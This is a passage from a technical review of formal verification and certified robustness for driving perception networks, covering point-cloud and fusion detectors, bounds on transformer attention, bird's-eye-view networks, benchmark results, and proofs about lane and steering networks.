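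The max pooling rule in their paper appears to be unsound. When no point is certain to have the highest value, the rule takes the value of the point with the highest upper limit as an upper bound on the maximum. In the earlier example, this gives y ≤ x₂. If x₁ is 0.25 and x₂ is 0, the maximum is 0.25, but the rule gives an upper bound of 0. If the software follows the printed rule, its results for networks with max pooling are not proofs, and some of their tightness advantage over 3DCertify may come from this error. The alignment networks also contain max pooling. The results for average pooling without alignment do not depend on the rule, and they show a similar speed-up.

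### Added and removed points

Neither tool certifies robustness to added or deleted points. Lorenz and colleagues mention PointGuard, a 2021 smoothing method that gives probabilistic certificates against a few such changes.

A vote over random subsets of the points can provide such a certificate. Suppose an object has 1,024 points and a classifier labels many random subsets of 16 points each. Suppose also that it would label 80% of all possible subsets "car". If an attacker adds 20 points, 73% of the new cloud's 16-point subsets contain none of them. These are the original subsets, so 80% of them are still labelled "car", which guarantees "car" at least 59% of the new vote however the other subsets are labelled. If the attacker deletes 20 points instead, "car" keeps at least 72%. Like other smoothing certificates, this one holds only with a preset confidence.

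With 64 points per subset, only about 28% of subsets would avoid all 20 added points, so the same argument would no longer guarantee a majority. Smaller subsets give stronger certificates but give the classifier less of the object to work with. A distant pedestrian may return only a handful of points, so removing a few could remove most of the evidence.

### Why voxels are an obstacle

Lidar detectors commonly divide space into cells before the main network runs. VoxelNet and SECOND use small boxes called voxels, and PointPillars uses vertical columns called pillars. The main network's input can therefore jump when a point moves slightly. For example, if the only point in a pillar is 1 millimetre from the edge and moves 2 millimetres across it, that pillar becomes empty and its neighbour becomes occupied. 3DCertify's tangents cannot bound this change because the function has no derivative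 at the jump.

With pillars 16 centimetres wide, about 23% of evenly spread points lie within 1 centimetre of a side. If a car has 1,000 points and each can move by 1 centimetre in each direction, roughly 234 of them can change pillar, so there are at least 2²³⁴, or about 10⁷⁰, possible assignments of points to pillars. A verifier can avoid listing them by bounding each pillar's features over all the points that might be in it, but these bounds include many impossible combinations, such as the same point being in two pillars at once.

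A rotation has only one parameter, so a verifier could split the range of angles wherever a point crosses a pillar boundary. Within each piece, every point would stay in the same pillar. A car with 1,000 points might need a few hundred pieces per degree, and each piece would require its own proof for the whole detector.

Sparse convolution also makes verification harder because the input determines which calculations the network performs. A region 70 metres long, 80 metres wide and 4 metres high contains about 90 million voxels of 5 × 5 × 10 centimetres, and a scan of 100,000 points can occupy at most about 0.1% of them. SECOND therefore computes convolutions only around occupied voxels. A sound verifier would have to include every voxel that might become occupied and allow for it staying empty.

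### Certifying camera and lidar together

Smoothing avoids these obstacles because it needs only the detector's outputs. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to fusion networks and presents its method as the first certified defence for them. The perturbation either turns the vehicle ahead by up to 30 degrees in each direction or moves it to a distance of 10 to 15 metres. Both sensors record the same change, so a single parameter describes it even though it alters thousands of pixels and points.

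For a rotation, COMMIT works as follows:

1. It divides the 60-degree range into 600 pieces of 0.1 degrees.
2. For one angle in each piece, it takes the image and lidar scan from a simulator and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the pair.
3. It measures how much the image and the scan change across the piece, and uses this to choose which percentiles of the outputs give valid limits for the median.
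4. It takes the worst limit over all 600 pieces.

Image and lidar noise can have different strengths, σₓ and σₚ. If the image changes by Mₓ and the scan by Mₚ in the ℓ2 norm, the combined change, in noise standard deviations, is

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

When both noise strengths are 0.25, an image change of 0.2 and a scan change of 0.15 combine to exactly 1. The 15.9th percentile of the confidence scores is therefore a lower limit for the median throughout the piece.

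This step assumes, without proof, that two inputs within a piece never differ by more than the inputs at its ends. Huang and colleagues say the assumption is hard to prove and support it with plots of randomly chosen pairs. An edge pixel could break it by changing and then changing back within the piece. The theory also represents every scan as a fixed number of points, so its distance formula does not directly cover points that appear or vanish as the car turns.

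The simulated images are only 64 × 87 pixels, and larger images would be harder to certify. If the permitted error is divided equally among the 600 pieces, 1,000 samples per piece are too few to support a percentile below about 0.9%, which limits the combined change to 2.35. With σₓ at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the image can then change by at most 0.59 across a piece, even if the scan does not change. One pixel switching from black to white exceeds this limit, so a full-size image would probably need much finer pieces, like those used in pixel-wise smoothing over camera positions.

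### Bounding a three-dimensional box

COMMIT separately certifies that the detector reports the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.8 and that the predicted box has a sufficient IoU with the true one, now measured by volume.

Seven numbers define a three-dimensional box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. Smoothing gives a range for each. COMMIT then encloses every possible footprint of the box on the road in one convex shape, and subtracts the area of this shape that lies outside the true footprint from the area of the box. This gives a lower limit on the overlap in area, which COMMIT multiplies by the smallest overlap in height.

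Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector's only error is in the position of the centre, by up to 20 centimetres both lengthwise and sideways. The shape enclosing every possible box measures 4.4 × 2.4 metres, or 10.56 square metres, of which 2.56 lie outside the true footprint. The overlap is therefore at least 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 square metres, and the IoU is at least 5.44/10.56, or 0.52. The true minimum is 0.75. The bound is lower because it subtracts area on all four sides, although a box of the correct size can't stick out on opposite sides. Slightly larger error ranges would push the bound below 0.5 even though every possible box would still overlap the car well.

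### Does fusion beat a single sensor?

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, using 62 scenes for each transformation. They varied the location and colour of the car ahead, and included scenes with and without buildings and pedestrians. MonoCon uses only camera images, and SECOND uses only lidar. CLOCs combines candidate boxes from a camera detector with those from SECOND, and FocalsConv is a fusion network built on sparse convolution. The table gives the percentage of scenes certified for confidence, then the percentage certified for an IoU of at least 0.5.

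| Detector | Sensors | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 65 / 42 | 27 / 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 89 / 100 | 50 / 53 | 68 / 79 | 61 / 48 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

CLOCs is the only detector with a certificate for both properties in every column, but the two certificates may apply to different scenes. At ±30 degrees, 31 of the 62 scenes have a certificate for confidence and 33 have one for IoU, so as few as two scenes could have both. No single detector achieved the paper's headline results of 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU under rotation, which combine figures from FocalsConv and CLOCs.

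Fusion models did not always do better than single-sensor models in these results. At ±20 degrees of rotation, the lidar-only model SECOND had a certified IoU in every scene, while the fusion model CLOCs had one in 69% of scenes. When the distance changed, FocalsConv, another fusion model, did worse than the camera-only MonoCon. Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones, but that the way they combine the data matters. The second claim has stronger support.

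Many of the zeros reflect loose bounds rather than detector failures. Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst case on a grid ten times as fine as the certification pieces. In that search, the smoothed SECOND and FocalsConv kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in every scene for a car between 10 and 11 metres away, yet neither had a certificate for any scene. SECOND's zeros for confidence arose differently, because its scores fell below the 0.8 threshold in most scenes under rotation even without smoothing. Its boxes stayed accurate, so a lower threshold might change the ranking.

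Certifying one scene against rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector. At 30 runs per second, that would take 5.6 hours, or about two weeks for all 62 scenes. Huang and colleagues point out that certification is done before deployment. As with any smoothed detector, the vehicle would still need to run the detector on many noisy copies of each frame. If the lidar coordinates are in metres, the noise typically moves each point by 25 centimetres along each axis in the rotation tests and by 50 centimetres in the distance tests, which is large compared with the width of a pedestrian.

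Each certificate has an overall confidence of 95%, so about three in 62 could be false. The simulated scenes are also far easier than real ones. MonoCon finds every car in them, but its average precision for cars on the real driving dataset KITTI is only 19%.

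## Why are vision transformers and bird's-eye-view networks hard to verify?

A convolution multiplies uncertain pixel values by weights that stay fixed after training, so a verifier can handle it exactly. Every transformer layer computes some of its multipliers from the image, so both factors in those products are uncertain when the image can change, as in PointNet's alignment networks. Many driving networks also use transformers to combine images from several cameras into a map of the road seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV).

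### What a verifier has to bound in self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or token. Self-attention updates each token with information from the others. It first multiplies every token by fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax then turns token i's scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

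aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The verifier must therefore handle products of uncertain numbers twice, when queries are multiplied by keys and when attention weights are multiplied by values. A driving image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, split into patches of 16 × 16, has 8,192 tokens, so each attention head computes 67 million scores, each of which is a sum of products.

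Softmax is hard to bound because each weight's exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose two tokens have scores s₁ and s₂, each in [−1, 1]. Each exponential then lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one interval by the other puts the first weight, a₁, in [0.07, 3.69], although a weight can never exceed 1. The upper limit comes from using 2.72 for the first exponential in the numerator and 0.37 for the same exponential in the denominator. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) removes the repetition and gives a₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)). Since s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, the true range of the weight is [0.12, 0.88].

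Layer normalisation has a similar problem. It subtracts a token's average from each of its numbers, which is linear, and then divides by the token's standard deviation, which is not. Suppose a token has two numbers, one between 1 and 3 and the other fixed at 0. After the subtraction, the first number lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does the standard deviation. Interval division gives a range from 0.33 to 3, but the number and the standard deviation are always equal, so the true result is 1 (ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If a token's numbers are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero and the division magnifies small changes.

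### Why the worst softmax output lies at a corner

Suppose a verifier has an interval for each of a token's attention scores. Together these intervals form a box with one dimension per score. To bound a later output from below, such as the score for "pedestrian", the verifier needs the minimum of c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K over this box, where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and cⱼ is the least that token j can contribute per unit of weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that this minimum lies at a corner of the box and gives a fast way to find it.

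To see why, we can fix every score except one and let y be the exponential of that score. The sum is then (cy + A)/(y + D), where A and D come from the other tokens. Its slope is (cD − A)/(y + D)², whose sign does not depend on y. The sum therefore only rises or only falls as the score increases, so it is smallest at one end of the score's interval. Moving each score in turn to the end that makes the sum smaller leads to a corner, where every score is at an end of its interval.

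The box has 2^K corners, but the verifier has to check only K + 1 of them. The minimum occurs when tokens with small contributions get as much weight as possible. If the tokens are sorted from smallest to largest contribution, this happens at a corner where the first m tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some m from 0 to K.

For example, suppose three patches contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the pedestrian score, and their attention scores each lie in [−1, 1]. The four candidates are 1.67, 0.53, 0.72 and 1.67, so the pedestrian score is at least 0.53. Bounding each weight separately would give a looser bound of 0.32, because it allows all three weights to be at their lowest together, which is impossible.

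Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers. The table shows the share of images with a proof. The digit models contain little besides attention. The last two rows show results for one complete transformer block with four heads, using the better of the two bounds.

| Images | Tokens | Noise per value | CROWN | With corner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
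| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | – | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | – | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.02 is about five grey levels. The digit rows count only images that the model classifies correctly. The other two rows count all images, of which the models classify 70.8% and 34.6% correctly. The corner search helps a great deal with two classes, but with ten classes most images still have no proof.

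On selected small attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound. In one setting with four tokens and noise of 0.05, the method certified 62.5% of the trials, while branch and bound certified 50.0% within its 600-second limit. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection. These times do not apply to complete blocks, where computing the intervals for the scores and values takes far longer than the corner search.

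More tokens can make proofs much harder. On synthetic attention problems with noise of 0.02, the share of problems certified fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. Training matters too, since more proofs succeeded for the digit model with 49 tokens than for the one with 16.

No sound method that uses only the contributions and the score intervals can give a tighter bound than the corner search. Tightening the bound requires information that the intervals leave out, such as how the scores vary together.

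### A second plane for query times key

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves an earlier step, the bound on the product of a query entry p and a key entry q. For example, when p is between 1 and 2 and q is between 3 and 5, 3DVerifier bounded pq from above by the plane 5p + q − 5. The transformer verifier that Liu and colleagues use as their baseline uses the same rule.

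The plane 3p + 2q − 6 is also a valid upper bound, and each plane is tighter in a different part of the range. At p = 2 and q = 3, where the product is 6, the first plane gives 8 and the second gives 6. At p = 1 and q = 5, where the product is 5, the first plane gives 5 and the second gives 7.

Using whichever plane is lower at each point would be tighter still, but the result has a crease, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead write the lower of two planes U₁ and U₂ as

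U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing the ReLU with CROWN's lower line, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1, gives the single plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, which is sound for every α in that range. One version of the method, BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps until the proof succeeds, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

The BuFFeT experiments used ten text classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. Eight have one to six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. The other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each of the 1,400 tasks changed the numbers representing a single word, and the verifier searched for the largest change it could certify, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to those numbers.

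With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method on one dataset and slightly better on the other. With six layers, its gradient version certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did, and on TinyBERT up to 2.7 times as large. These are best-case gains, and they require a longer running time. Camera noise is also harder to handle than a one-word change because it alters every token at once.

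### Is softmax or the product the harder part?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi argue that softmax attention makes transformers hard to verify. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the difficulty comes from the product of query and key. Finding the exact worst case for a single head takes polynomial time if the query is fixed, but is NP-hard if the query can vary, even with only two tokens that each vary within a box.

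The corner search supports Ataei's view. Once the score intervals are known, sorting them is enough to solve the softmax problem exactly. The verifier loses much of the precision earlier, when it replaces the products with independent intervals.

Ataei therefore bounds a whole attention head in one optimisation problem. A matrix represents all the products of uncertain quantities, and requiring it to be positive semidefinite keeps the attention weights linked to the values they multiply. For softmax, the method uses the logarithm t of each weight a. The condition a ≥ exp(t) is convex, so the optimiser can impose it exactly. The opposite condition, a ≤ exp(t), is not convex, so the method replaces the curve with a straight line joining its two ends.

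That line lies above the curve by at most a_max × w²/8, where a_max is the weight's upper limit and w is the width of the range of t. In the two-token example, w is 2 and the line is up to 0.18 above the curve, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. If the scores lie in [−0.1, 0.1] instead, w is 0.2 and the error is below 0.003. Ataei proves that the error of the whole bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, while the error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the size.

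On GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, the bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN for every head, typically by four to 20 times. But each bound covers only one head and one direction of its output. A proof about a whole network would also have to account for the layer normalisations and the ordinary layers between the heads.

### The competition's vision transformers

Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark with two vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters each. The networks classify 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs in which every colour value can change by up to one intensity level (an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255).

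| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Image patches | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it divides by a constant. The 2026 methods also mostly avoid having to verify layer normalisation's division. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's models have no layer normalisation, the standard text models of Liu and colleagues leave out the division, and Ataei applies the perturbation after normalisation, to the tokens that a head reads.

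The benchmark has 100 images per network, with a time limit of 100 seconds for each. Its designers removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. The results therefore show how many moderately hard queries a tool can settle, and they can't be used to estimate what share of all images is robust.

| Tool | Proven, out of 200 |
|---|---|
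| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier, because the designers removed most images with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. It also settled only 49 of 200 queries about convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are more reliable evidence of what current tools can do.

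Some of n2v's 20 results may not be deterministic proofs, because the tool also offers a conformal method and the results do not show which method it used. NNV and SuperSimple also entered this benchmark but settled none of its instances. SuperSimple may have failed because it does not use splitting or because it does not use a graphics processor.

Another benchmark, cGAN, is closer to driving. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay near the given distance. Some of these networks are vision transformers, and the largest network in the benchmark has 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN still settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving the property in eight and finding violations in 12. It probably could do so because only five input numbers vary. The results do not show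 which of the proofs involve a transformer.

### From several cameras to one map

None of the certificates described so far covers a BEV network or a detection transformer, and neither do the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Two well-known BEV designs show what a verifier would have to bound. Lift-Splat, from 2020, predicts the depth of each part of an image and uses it to place image features on the map. BEVFormer, from 2022, uses attention to fill the map.

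Randomized smoothing could certify either design without bounding any of its operations, as COMMIT did for fusion detectors, but the certified changes would be tiny. Six colour cameras of 1,600 × 900 pixels produce 25.9 million values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 allows a change of only 0.0125 of a grey level per value if the change is spread evenly.

Using six cameras adds computation to a deterministic proof but no new kind of operation. The same backbone usually processes each image, so a verifier can bound each camera's features separately, using the same methods as for any convolutional network. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support such networks. If all six images vary, bounding their features takes about six times as much computation as for one camera. To prove a claim about dirt on one lens, the verifier only has to bound that camera's features, because the features from the other five stay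 constant.

Lift-Splat's projection also has a sound relaxation. For each position in the camera's feature grid, the network predicts a score for every possible depth, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The network then multiplies the image feature by each weight and adds the result to the map cell at that depth. The camera's calibration fixes the cell for each position and depth, so features can't move between cells as lidar points can between pillars. That leaves softmax and a product to relax, as in attention.

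Suppose a pedestrian feature of strength 1 could be at 10 or 20 metres, and both depth scores lie in [−1, 1]. The cell at each distance then receives between 0.12 and 0.88, and the two amounts always add up to 1. If a verifier bounds the cells separately, its bounds also cover impossible cases where both cells receive 0.12 and the pedestrian almost vanishes, or both receive 0.88 and there seem to be two pedestrians. The corner search should avoid some of this looseness, because the effect of one image feature on a later score is a softmax-weighted sum of contributions.

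With six cameras, a grid of 8 × 22 positions per camera, 41 depths and 64 features, Lift-Splat's projection requires bounding about 2.8 million products. α,β-CROWN already handles softmax and products in the ViT benchmark, so the difficulty seems to be the projection's size and loose bounds more than missing theory.

### Sampling at positions that depend on the image

BEVFormer gives every map cell a query. Comparing each query with every image feature, as ordinary attention does, would take too much computation, so BEVFormer uses deformable attention. From each query, the network computes a few positions in the camera features and a weight for each, reads the features there by interpolation, and adds up the weighted results.

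Interpolation has a sound relaxation that needs only familiar operations. Reading a row of features f₁, f₂, … at position p gives

Σₖ fₖ × ReLU(1 − |p − k|).

At p = 2.3, for example, this is 0.7f₂ + 0.3f₃. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so a verifier that supports ReLU and multiplication could bound the whole expression. In two dimensions, each feature is multiplied by two such factors, one for each direction.

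The amount of computation depends on how far the sampling position can move. If it is fixed, the calculation uses four neighbouring features. If it can move by two cells in any direction, as many as 36 features may matter, and each term is a product of three uncertain numbers. For example, a network that reads 32 positions for each cell of a 200 × 200 map has 1.28 million positions per layer, and about 46 million terms if each position can reach 36 features. A simpler bound needs less computation because it assumes only that an interpolated value stays within the range of the features it combines. But if the 36 features include both a pedestrian and the road behind, this bound allows the network to read either one.

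The first layer is much easier to verify. Its positions and weights depend only on the queries, which start as learned constants. If the map from the previous frame is also held constant, the first layer reads the same positions with the same weights for every image, so it is linear in the camera features. The positions vary with the image only from the second layer on, because by then the queries contain information from the image.

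Ladner and colleagues collected descriptions of verification tools, and none lists interpolation at computed positions as a supported operation. PyRAT can bound the floor function, which finds the cell containing a position, but reading a feature when the cell number is uncertain is a separate operation. Rewriting the layer with ReLUs would avoid this gap but would make the network to be verified much larger.

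### Memory of past frames

BEVFormer also uses the previous map to compute the next one. The simplest way to verify this is to treat the previous map as exact and perturb only the current images. The proof then does not cover a disturbance that lasts for several frames, such as glare or a dirty lens.

A verifier can cover a disturbance that lasts several frames by joining copies of the network, one for each frame. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all support recurrent networks, which have the same structure. But each copy adds its own images and attention layers, and any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next frame. If the bounds on the map widened by 20% per frame, they would be six times as wide after ten frames and 237 times as wide after 30, or one second of driving at 30 frames per second.

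A proof for an unlimited number of frames needs a set of maps that the network cannot leave. If the verifier shows that every map in the set leads to another map in the set under all allowed images, the result holds for as long as the disturbance stays within its limits. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark contains properties of this kind for control systems, and three tools settled all 12 of its queries. Those systems have only two to six state variables, while a map of 200 × 200 cells with 256 numbers per cell has 10.2 million numbers.

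### Object queries

Detection transformers, which began with DETR in 2020, replace the dense grid of candidate boxes with a fixed list of object queries. Each query collects information from the image or map and outputs either one box or "no object". BEVFormer can use this type of detection head.

This design normally needs no non-maximum suppression, which is an obstacle to verifying YOLO detectors. A proof about the queries' output boxes and scores therefore also covers the detector's final result, apart from a simple confidence threshold.

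The queries start as learned constants here too. In the basic design, they first exchange information with each other, which gives the same result for every image. They are therefore still fixed when they first attend to the image features, and only the keys and values vary, which is the case Ataei can solve exactly in polynomial time. After the first layer, the queries also depend on the image, which is the NP-hard case.

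Attention between queries takes a lot of computation to bound. With 900 queries, each head computes 810,000 attention scores from products of uncertain numbers. A small change in the image can also shift a pedestrian from one query to another, so the property has to allow different queries to find the pedestrian in different images. To prove it, the verifier must track the detection scores of several queries together, since each may fall below the threshold for some images.

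## What has been proven about lane and waypoint networks, and can a pipeline be verified in parts?

No published formal proof appears to cover a standard lane-detection network such as LaneNet, Ultra Fast Lane Detection or PolyLaneNet. Researchers have proven properties of small networks that output a distance or a steering command, and of the last layers of a larger network that outputs a waypoint. Others leave the perception network unverified and either check its outputs while the car drives or prove that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate its errors.

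### Lane-detection networks

Claims that lane-detection networks are robust rest on tests. *LaneNet* (2018), for example, calls its network robust to similar-looking objects because the network never mistook a painted arrow for a lane edge in the examples.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested attacks on four types of network trained on TuSimple, a public dataset of road video. SCNN kept the highest accuracy, but the attack bent its lines heavily. PolyLaneNet's lines looked the most robust because they generally stayed parallel to the real ones. A proof that most points on a line stay near their labels could therefore hold even if the line bends out of the lane.

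*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) gives the closest result on TuSimple images. Its networks output a single number, the horizontal position of the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image. During training, Cheng penalised a network whenever a change of up to 0.01 in each value of a late layer might move the output more than 10 pixels from the label. The 10-pixel tolerance reflects how much two quick attempts to label the same image often differ.

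If the penalty reaches zero, a theorem guarantees the output for every image whose late-layer values are within 0.01 of those of a training image. The penalty never reached zero, so the theorem does not apply to the training set as a whole. Cheng instead tested the networks with a simple attack. For some networks, moving the output by 80 pixels took a larger change to the image than before, while others hardly improved.

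### Verifying only the last layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network that Audi developed as a backup for a conventional perception system. The network reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and the car's orientation there. One goal was to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. This is hard because nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels, and because such networks can have millions of neurons. The paper does not give the size of Audi's network or the verification time.

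The method avoids both problems by ignoring most of the network:

1. Cut the network at a layer close to the output. The values at this layer are the features.
2. Train a small classifier to decide from the features whether the road bends right, until it is correct on every training image.
3. Run the network on the training images and record the lowest and highest value of each feature, and of the difference between neighbouring features.
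4. Ask an exact solver whether any features within these ranges make the classifier answer "bends right" while the last layers steer far left.

Suppose two features, n₁ and n₂, both lie between 0 and 1 in the recordings. The last layers steer by 20n₁ − 15n₂ degrees, where positive means right, and the classifier reports a right bend when n₁ is at least 0.6. The lowest possible steering angle in a right bend is 20 × 0.6 − 15 × 1 = −3 degrees, which rules out steering 10 degrees left. If the recordings also show that n₂ never exceeds n₁ by more than 0.1, the lowest angle rises to 20 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.7 = 1.5 degrees. The network then always steers right in these bends, but perhaps so little that it goes almost straight.

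The results for Audi's network were similar. Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

The proof covers only the layers after the cut, and it assumes that the classifier recognises every right bend. If it misses some, Cheng and colleagues reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a right bend the classifier misses. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be much smaller than the share of right bends the proof leaves out. If 10% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses 5% of those, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof does not cover 5% of right bends.

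The classifier also depends on the same features as the steering output. If glare makes the early layers represent a right bend as a left bend, the classifier will output "no right bend" and the car may steer left, even though the proof still holds.

The proof also holds only if the features stay within the recorded ranges for every image the car processes. Cheng and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that checks this for each frame and raises a warning if a value falls outside its range. The check is fast, but a warning means only that the proof no longer applies, so the car still needs a safe response.

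Warnings could also be frequent. With 10,000 recorded images, a new image drawn the same way has up to a 1 in 10,001 chance of exceeding the highest recorded value of a given feature, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. With 100 features and 99 differences, up to 4% of images could trigger a warning, or about one frame per second at 30 frames per second. Recording more images would reduce the warnings but widen the ranges, which makes the property harder to prove.

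A sound verifier could instead compute the ranges from all possible pixel values, which would remove the need for a monitor. But according to Cheng and colleagues, this approach always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

The method also works only for scene properties that the late layers still represent. A classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded that information.

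### An image generator in place of the camera

Serrano and colleagues replace the camera with an image generator and verify the generator and the distance-estimating network together. The only inputs that vary are then the distance and heading, rather than all the pixels.

Both networks are tiny. The images have 16 × 16 pixels, almost all black or white, and the distance network has a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. The solver checked the 0.25-metre limit in 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians. It proved the limit in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide 126. This took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once, so the average was at most 2.6 hours per cell.

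A second experiment added a variable for gaps in the lane marking and relaxed the limit to 0.5 metres. The solver proved that the limit held in 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

The proofs hold for every image the generator produces in a proven cell, but not for camera images. Serrano and colleagues trained the generator on processed images from a simulator, and its copies had a structural similarity of 0.823 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Extending the proofs to cover noise around each generated image would not help much, because noise large enough to cover a shifted edge would also allow images with no line, as it would with a rotated camera.

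The value of proofs in the cGAN benchmark, which includes much larger networks, also depends on how realistic its generated images are. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, say it is still unclear whether such generators can validly replace the real environment.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

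Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use simulator images directly instead of training a generator. For each position on a route, the simulator CARLA renders the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. The verified set contains every blend of the two images,

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

One study verified four networks that steer a car at 20 miles per hour, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. For each of two roads, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on all four conditions. At each position along the road, CROWN bounds how far a condition can move the network's steering from its output in clear conditions. Splitting the range of s into 16 pieces keeps the bounds tight, but it means the arterial road's 133 positions need 2,128 bounds for each condition. These take a few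 minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

The space beside the car, 0.668 metres on each side, determines the permitted steering error. An error of Δδ radians that lasts T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about v²T²Δδ/(2L). With T set to 1.85 seconds, the limit is 0.84 degrees, but at 30 metres per second it would be 0.075 degrees.

Ghalan and colleagues certify a network if its average steering error over the whole route stays within the limit, whatever value s takes at each position. The table compares the certificates with simulated laps in each condition at full strength.

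| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | In lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four conditions | In lane, certified | In lane, certified | In lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four conditions | In lane, not certified | In lane, not certified | In lane, certified |

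The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases. The highway results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ghalan and colleagues chose T using the highway laps. They then used the same value on the arterial road.

Averaging over the whole route is a more serious weakness, because a car can leave its lane while its average error is within the limit. On the arterial road, the network trained on clear images left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, both at full strength. Its average error at that strength was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. It failed certification because the average was higher at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane, but the laps used full strength.

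An average can stay within the limit despite a short, dangerous error. If the steering error were ten times the limit at five positions in a row and zero at the other 128, the average would be only 0.38 of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues also tested the single worst frame, but that test rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds would be closer to the formula, which assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds.

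The blends also model weather imperfectly. In the standard fog model, if dense fog leaves a distant object 1% of its contrast, fog half as dense leaves 10%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves 50.5%, so distant lane markings are much easier to see in the blend than in real light fog.

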